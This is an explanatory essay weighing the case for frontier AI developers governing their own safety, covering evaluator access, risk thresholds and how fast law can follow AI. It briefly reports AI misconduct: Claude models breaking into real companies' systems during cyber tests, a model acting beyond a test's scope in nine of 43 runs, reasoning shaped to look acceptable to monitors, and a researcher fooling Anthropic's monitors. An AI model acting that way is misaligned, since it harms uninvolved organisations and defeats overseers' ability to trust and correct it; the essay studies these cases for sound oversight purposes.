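# The case for developer-led self-governance of frontier AI

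## What developer-led self-governance is and how the argument for it runs

Under developer-led self-governance, the companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, set the safety rules for their own work, alone or together, without a law that compels them to. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. The rules cover matters such as which dangerous abilities a company tests a new model for, who outside the company may examine it, and what findings would make the company hold it back.

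Supporters of developer-led self-governance argue that developers understand the technology better than any regulator, can change their practices quickly, and can apply one policy in every country they serve. Critics doubt that a company will follow its own rule when that means holding back a profitable product.

In December 2026 the United States relied mostly on self-governance at the federal level. Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was keeping its own rules for frontier models private. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described the position as "no new laws, no real enforcement", although the heads of several developers were by then asking for regulation.

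### Four jobs and five arrangements

Governing frontier AI involves at least four jobs, and different people can do each of them, so the choice is not simply between companies and the state. Someone has to write the standard that developers must meet, someone has to check whether they meet it, and someone needs the power to punish a breach with a fine, a ban on release or the loss of a certificate. Someone also has to pay for all this, and who pays matters because an inspector who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to go easy on that developer.

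The table places five arrangements in order, from the least public authority to the most.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who punishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own policy | The company | Its staff, or auditors it hires | Its management and board | The company |
| Joint industry code | Several companies together | Each company, or a shared body | Fellow members, by publicity or expulsion | The members |
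| Supervised self-regulatory organization | An industry body, with a government agency approving its rules | The body's examiners | The body, with the agency able to step in | The members |
| Licensed private regulators | Government sets the results; the private regulator sets the methods | The private regulator | The private regulator and the government, which can also withdraw its licence | Developers, through fees |
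| Direct government regulation | A government agency | The agency's inspectors | The agency or the courts | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees |

A single company's policy usually takes the form of a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks cover a few capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. For each one, the developer sets a threshold and describes the tests that show whether a model is getting close. For any model that reaches the threshold, it commits to tighter security around the weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can do with the model. The document usually states who inside the company makes the decision. Google DeepMind first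 published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and organised it around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an internal body, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, reviews how the company carries out the framework.

Google therefore writes the standard, checks it and pays for it. Punishment is less of an internal matter than it was, because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek penalties from those that don't follow it. Developers still decide most of what the framework contains. Even a voluntary public commitment can carry legal risk. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and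 AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators.

In a joint industry code, rivals agree on shared practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power for the Forum and other consortia. Such groups are weakest at punishment, since a member that dislikes a ruling can leave. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, lists membership, certification and access to markets as the means a private body still has to enforce its rules. Losing a certificate that customers insisted on would hurt a developer's business. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, also treats antitrust law, which restricts agreements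 between competitors, as the main legal limit on private governance. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 belongs with joint industry codes because it would have no government oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The planners took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms and is paid for by them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion is a stronger threat than it would be in a voluntary group. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the Trump administration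 could soon converge on a similar body for frontier AI.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a newer approach, in which governments require developers to buy regulatory services from government-licensed private firms. Government would decide what the rules must achieve, and the private regulators would look for the best technical means. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, present the scheme as a way to avoid the faults of both detailed government rules and excessive delegation to industry. Some related proposals call the private firms independent verification organizations and offer developers who use them a safe harbour, meaning protection from some legal liability.

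At the opposite end from self-governance, a government agency does nearly all the governing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for an "FAA for AI", a reference to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. This AI agency could block a model's release.

Separating the jobs helps show disagreements that the word "regulation" hides. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in the summer of 2026. All three wanted a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have, which is mostly a dispute about who should punish violations. Others would take jobs away from developers without giving them to the state. *Trump just explained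 why an AI agency cannot work* (Gadinis, 2026) calls for independent standard-setting and auditing on top of the companies' existing safety systems, and opposes a regulator under White House control.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of self-governance rarely set out every step of their case in one place. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Making frontier AI safe depends on knowledge that developers hold and outsiders mostly lack.
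2. Safety practice must change faster than law can change.
3. Detailed law would fix in place techniques that soon go out of date.
4. Company policies reach places that national laws do not.
5. Developers will use this position to protect the public, even at a cost to themselves.

Conclusion: developers should lead in governing frontier AI.

The knowledge in premise 1 includes what went into a model's training, how the model behaved in internal tests and which safeguards failed. President Trump gave a popular version of this premise after meeting the developers in September 2026, when he told reporters that it was very hard for someone from outside to get into the models because they are "very complex" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

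Premise 2 is a case of what scholars of technology law call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave an example on the same day when he said that technological change and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI, whose report was less than two years old. Only technological change supports the premise, because lack of consensus is a political failure that would stall a law even if the technology did not change.

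Premise 3 differs from the pacing problem because a law can arrive on time and still become outdated. This happens when legislators choose a prescriptive rule, which names the technique or procedure a company must use. For instance, a statute might require a particular test for dangerous chemistry knowledge, and two years later companies might still have to run the test even though it has become useless. As Gavoor puts it, in a line quoted in an essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of much regulation, adds that prescriptive rules often do more harm than good when regulators know little about a technology's risks and benefits. Both points are weaker against an outcome-based rule, which sets the result a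 developer must reach and leaves the method open.

The fourth premise rests on what scholars call transnational private governance, rules made by private bodies that take effect across borders. If a developer trains its model to refuse help with nerve agents, the refusal normally applies to users wherever they are. A national statute binds only companies that the country's authorities can reach, but these often include foreign companies that sell there, so the advantage of self-governance is one of degree.

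### Ability and will

Premises 1 to 4 concern whether developers could govern frontier AI better than a legislature or an agency could. The conclusion also depends on premise 5, which concerns whether they would do so. Suppose a developer's testers find, a week before a launch, that a new model can write working attacks on hospital networks. The testers are the people best placed to notice this. They could add a safeguard within days, without waiting for a legislature, and it would protect hospitals in every country where the company sells the model. But the company might still launch on schedule without the safeguard because a rival is about to ship.

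The first premise makes the fifth harder to test, because if only a developer's own staff can judge how dangerous a model is, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the developer decided carefully or just did what suited it.

Advocates nonetheless often don't say whether developers are willing to govern themselves. The City Journal essay is mostly about the slowness of government, and it treats getting fierce competitors to collaborate as the biggest hurdle. When it does discuss motive, it appeals to self-interest, arguing that industries regulate themselves partly to keep the state away. Gavoor likewise tries to show that credible self-regulation can be economically rational. Self-interest is a respectable substitute for premise 5, since a developer that fears a harsh law may accept a burdensome rule of its own without any public spirit. This holds only while a harsh law remains a real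 possibility.

Some developers state the premise themselves, and Amodei has given it the fullest form. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers who care about it, and competitors then copy the practice to keep up. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he accepts in the same passage that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. In September 2026 the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summarised their stance as safety over growth, "even at a cost". The announcement is evidence of what the companies intended at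 the time, but much weaker evidence of what they would do once they had to bear that cost.

Another way to defend the premise is to deny that the cost exists. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he were right in every case, developers would need no unusual virtue, because the safe choice would also be the profitable one. But the case for outside rules concerns the occasions when the safe choice is not the profitable one. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, directs his criticism at those occasions in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which asks how to ensure that AI companies decide in the public interest.

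### A strong conclusion and a weak one

"Developers should lead" can mean two things. On the strong reading, developers should set the safety rules instead of government. On the weak reading, developers should go first, with government supervising, enforcing, or turning their best practices into law.

The Trump administration has come closest to the strong conclusion. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance spoke in September 2026 of a preference for working with AI companies "instead of regulating" them. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, welcomed that month's accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and he treated the accord as sufficient, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks has since also argued that legislation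 would amount to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees or part of it, because large developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones could not. Even the strong conclusion leaves ordinary law in place. Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to pursue people who misuse the models.

The City Journal essay shows how easily the two readings can be confused. It says that no one in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, which sounds like the strong conclusion. But it then proposes an industry-designed body to which Congress would later grant oversight and enforcement powers, which is the weak conclusion.

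Gavoor defends the weak conclusion at length. Since Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies' rules easier to challenge, he expects self-regulatory organizations to do much of the regulating in the near term. Federal purchasing standards could reinforce them, and later legislation could write the results into law and override conflicting state rules. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued similarly in Europe for industry practices that evolve alongside government oversight, as Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Amodei, the most prominent defender of premise 5, does not draw the strong conclusion from it. Despite his faith in the Race to the Top, he called the September accord only "a start" and has since proposed federal legislation.

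The conclusion that developers should replace government needs more support than the weak conclusion. It requires premise 5 to hold for every company at the frontier, even the least scrupulous, because nobody else has the authority to stop one that defects. Since the government has promised to stay out, premise 5 must also hold without the threat of regulation, which gives companies a reason to regulate themselves. The weak conclusion can survive some failures of will, provided that the government is able and ready to act. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability" if government never acts.

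## Do developers know best how to make frontier AI safe?

The first premise of the case for self-governance is strongest when it covers developers' skill as well as their information. People who train a frontier model learn things they never write down, such as how to tell whether a strange test result is a software bug or a warning. They also encounter each new danger first, because a model exists inside the company before anyone else can use it.

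### What developers have that outsiders lack

Developers often keep their most capable models for internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, covers one called Model 2 that Anthropic used only internally and judged slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. An outside tester with access only to the company's public products could not have tested it.

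Developers also know what happened during training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of Anthropic's disclosures, including that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its staff did not want, during a production run. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure. Overseers read that reasoning for signs of bad intent, and a model that gets better grades for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it then does. Someone who tested only the finished model would be unlikely to discover either fact.

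Developers also have transcripts, the records of what their models wrote and did. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

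Computing power matters for testing as well as for training. A model allowed to use more tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) can often solve harder problems, so a tester with little computing power may underestimate it. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023, reported that raising its caps on computing power changed both the capability it measured and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

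The July article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource for any new oversight body, and notes that this expertise is concentrated in the private sector, which pays more. Public bodies work on a modest scale. By May 2024, AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford and had more than 30 researchers on its technical team. The Alignment Project, a research fund AISI runs with partners, had £27 million spread over 60 projects by February 2026.

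Pay isn't the only obstacle. The US counterpart of AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days as its director, reportedly under pressure, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

There is a good case that developers are better placed to know how to make frontier AI safe, but they can still miss problems in their own systems. In the August report Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's first search for the break-ins also missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. The transcripts had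 been on the company's computers since January, but staff found them only in August, while assembling files that an outside evaluator had requested.

### The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models

In December 2026 AISI published the clearest recent test of whether a public body can judge a frontier model for itself. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier simulations, but it planted none in this one. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them work without human help.

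In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the detail:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
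| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test had several limits. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November. No defenders were working on the network, a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended, and the safeguards were switched off, unlike in the public product. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework.

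So an outside body, using its own test and a few days' access, reached the same view as the developer. Computing power was hardly an obstacle, since twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price. The larger expense was five months of skilled work, which a government institute was able to supply. This is strong evidence against the claim that outsiders can't understand frontier models, at least in cybersecurity, where governments have long employed experts and a tester can easily see whether the model got in. The evidence is weaker for dangers that are harder to score.

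AISI has also made mistakes. In an earlier test of Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident in August and has since changed the practice. Someone who trusts developers' expertise could cite this incident, but the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated also happened because a test environment was connected to the internet. In those cases, a contractor had built the environment for Anthropic's own evaluations, and the connection was accidental.

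### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering a conclusion.

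Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

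That last finding came from a few unpublished examples. METR learned much more from its next study, which had wider access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a concern because a company whose AI improves its AI might lose the time it needs to notice and fix problems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

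METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but also thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

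Readers of Anthropic's public report would have had trouble reaching that view. It described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's staff had less information than Anthropic's researchers but drew a more useful conclusion for the public from the same numbers.

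### A gap in access, a gap in knowledge, and a gap nobody has filled

In the METR cases, the reviewers seem to have lacked mainly access, since they knew what to ask for and could interpret what they got. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February edition, had already found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes in Anthropic's favour that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can cover an AI's written reasoning. Even so, the outsider found faults in a system that Anthropic was relying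 on.

Outside evaluators have usually had much less access. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies generally grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

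Anthropic has since gone further than it had to. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, and it kept no veto over the publication of their risk analyses, as Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. It did keep the right to redact confidential material. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that, for the November study of research speed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and a safety advocate might share it, but it leaves the public to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

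*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to people at the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged the social ties and shares a research centre with some developers' staff. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison supports Gyges's argument more than Amodei's, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

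A law could fix most of this. It could require developers to let approved evaluators examine internal models as well as released ones, set a minimum period for evaluations, and forbid developers from vetoing the conclusions. If a developer has good reason to redact evidence, the full version could go to an official bound to keep it secret. The main objection to this last step is security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Under the current voluntary arrangement in the United States, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before and after release.

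Where outsiders lack skill, a right of entry won't help. Building that skill takes longer and requires money for public institutes, competitive salaries, and careers that let people stay in evaluation. The Council on Foreign Relations authors propose scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators don't treat the job as a stop on the way to a developer. They also want companies to sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, so that they can't quietly withdraw either.

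Neither remedy helps with the questions that nobody can yet answer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of what the model could do, because it had no harder tasks ready. Developers have the same problem. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

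Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks this is the main problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says "nascent" is a generous description of the science of whether humans could lose control of AI, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a system might try to undermine its overseers. A model can do well on an alignment benchmark because it was trained to do well on it. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists elsewhere can check their judgement and companies can copy each other's methods.

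If she is right, premise 1 is true in a weaker sense than its supporters need. Developers know more than anyone else about frontier models, but they don't know enough about loss of control to be sure their methods work. When no one has the answer, there is good reason to let more people look at the evidence.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Even if developers are the best judges of how likely their models are to cause harm, how much risk the public should bear is a separate question, and a matter of values.

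An engineer might calculate that raising the water behind a dam by two metres would cut the electricity bills of a million households, but would also raise the yearly chance of a collapse from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If a collapse would kill all 3,000 people in the valley below, the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.03 a year to 0.3. The engineer may be the best person in the country to do that calculation. But engineering can't settle whether cheaper power is worth an extra 0.27 expected deaths a year, or whether the people in the valley should have to agree first, given that the savings may go to households elsewhere, so the engineer's opinion on those questions counts the same as anyone else's.

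The same is true of frontier AI. Anthropic and METR could agree that the risk from the July models was low without settling whether a low risk of catastrophe was acceptable, or to whom. Anthropic's August report includes a section on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. The engineer has no special right to weigh such benefits against the danger, and here the company doing the weighing also receives a good part of the benefit. Cotra argues that outside scientists could suffer from a loss of control as much as anyone but would gain far less than a company's employees from moving fast. She expects that standards they helped write would trade safety against speed very differently. Hadfield and Clark call the lack of a public voice a "democratic deficit", alongside the "technical deficit" of governments.

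OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that assessing a model's risk is separate from deciding whether to release it. The company rated the model "Critical" and released it with safeguards. AISI then confirmed that the rating was sound. But AISI is a research body with no power to decide whether a model with that rating should go on sale.

Defenders of developer leadership can reasonably reply that nobody can separate the estimate from the judgement in practice, because whoever designs the test also sets the threshold. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI explained this when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many", and whether a network with no defenders on duty counts as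 hardened. Only people who understand the attacks can do that well, but each choice makes a release easier or harder. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August risk reports.

Uncertainty mixes the two questions further. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3, so a warning line at two would fall in the middle of the range. To say whether the company had crossed it, someone would have to choose which mistake to risk. A false alarm would cost the company time and money, and a missed one could cost everyone else much more. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk: how much evidence a person should demand before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. (Companies also have financial reasons to discount a warning, but the problem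 would exist without them.)

The two questions are tangled, as the reply says, but that is a poor reason to leave both to developers. If designing a test involves judging how much danger the public should face, a developer that designs its own tests is already making that judgement for the public. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would therefore fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested" entirely from outside the industry, and use the companies' money and engineers to build shared testing tools.

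A legislature could make part of the judgement itself by naming the harms it most wants to prevent and deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear. It couldn't sensibly set a maximum probability of catastrophe, because no one can yet measure that probability reliably enough to enforce a limit. For now it would have to rely on what models can do in tests, and technical experts would have to design tests that reflect the law's aims. Developers would have a large say in that work, since they are usually the first to learn that a test has become too easy.

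## Can law keep up with the speed of AI development?

A developer may notice within weeks that a safety test has become too easy, but a legislature that wrote the test into a statute may need years to replace it. This mismatch, called the pacing problem, is the basis for the second premise of the case for self-governance.

### Where the idea comes from

As early as 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, wrote that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. The business and technology writer Larry Downes stated this as a general rule in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

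In his chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, attributed law's lag behind technology partly to legislators, who tend to write for current technology as if it would stay the same. Legal institutions have also become slower. American agencies must do more analysis than they once did before issuing a rule, which scholars call the "ossification" of rulemaking. Courts are also slow. When a federal appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, it judged conduct from six years earlier, a gap it said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

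Marchant proposed remedies that kept government involved, including quicker rulemaking, statutes that expire, and self-regulation under an agency's supervision. He thought supervised self-regulation would bring faster results but raise concerns about accountability and public participation. He also accepted that some slowness is useful, because people need to be able to predict what the law will be.

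David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, had described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. Passing laws faster would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because a parliament still wouldn't know which law to pass. Developers face the same dilemma. Collingridge's advice was to keep decisions decentralised, flexible and easy to correct. That lends some support to company policies, which are easy to revise, but not where mistakes are hard to correct, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights and can't get them back.

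### Five doublings in eighteen months

The most common measure of the speed of AI development comes from METR, the evaluation nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

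Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, the horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase, during the making of a rule that took 18 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, so they would reach 864 hours by the time the rule took effect, or about five months of full-time work.

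The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, a principal researcher on the original study, writing for METR (2026), put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, which would make the change over 18 months only six- to eightfold. The estimate of the current rate does seem fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. Even so, a 10% error either way would put the change over 18 months anywhere between 23-fold and 47-fold.

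A more important limitation is that the tasks are tidy and a computer can check most of the answers. According to the January note, horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, although newer models came closer than those from a year earlier.

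Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the calculation, because five doublings still multiply a shorter horizon by 32. Slower growth would change it, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

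How much a 32-fold change in ability weakens a law depends on what the law requires. A duty to report serious accidents within fifteen days works as well for a model that can do a month's work as for one that can do an hour's. But a rule that requires a review of every model able to do a day's programming might cover two models one year and nearly all of them the next.

Still, some of the changes that matter to regulators happen within months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. An American agency that had proposed a rule on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch might still have been reviewing public comments.

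### How long rules take

To make a binding rule, a US federal agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments for a month or two, answers the important ones, and often submits the rule to the White House for review. Opponents can then sue. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, so eighteen months would be quick. The table compares how long rulemaking takes with four other processes.

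| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021; in force August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025; fines for breaking them from August 2026 | 3 years 3 months to become law; 5 years 3 months to full enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Drafting began September 2024; published July 2025 | About 9 months |
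| US federal rules | 16 rules studied in 2009 | About 4 years on average; from 1 year to nearly 14 |
| White House framework for reviewing models | Ordered 2 June 2026; dated 31 July 2026 | 59 days |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework | Versions of September 2023, October 2024, March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026 | 6 weeks to 13 months between versions |

The comparison favors Anthropic, because the AI Act covers everything from hiring software to medical devices in 27 countries, while Anthropic's policy covers one company. The time between two versions of the policy also shows how often Anthropic changed it, not how long each change took to write. Even so, the difference is large. The European Commission's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to work them out while ChatGPT was spreading.

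The code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it in public drafts with nearly 1,000 participants. They missed their deadline by two months but still finished in less time than Anthropic took to produce the second version of its safety policy. Once a statute exists, filling in the details can take only months, even with the public involved. So premise 2 is strong for a statute written from scratch but much weaker for changes under a statute already in force.

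### A framework in 59 days

The US government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could act quickly on frontier AI. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, which would determine which models counted as "covered", and a voluntary framework for working with the developers of those models.

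The agencies met the deadline. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a licensing requirement.

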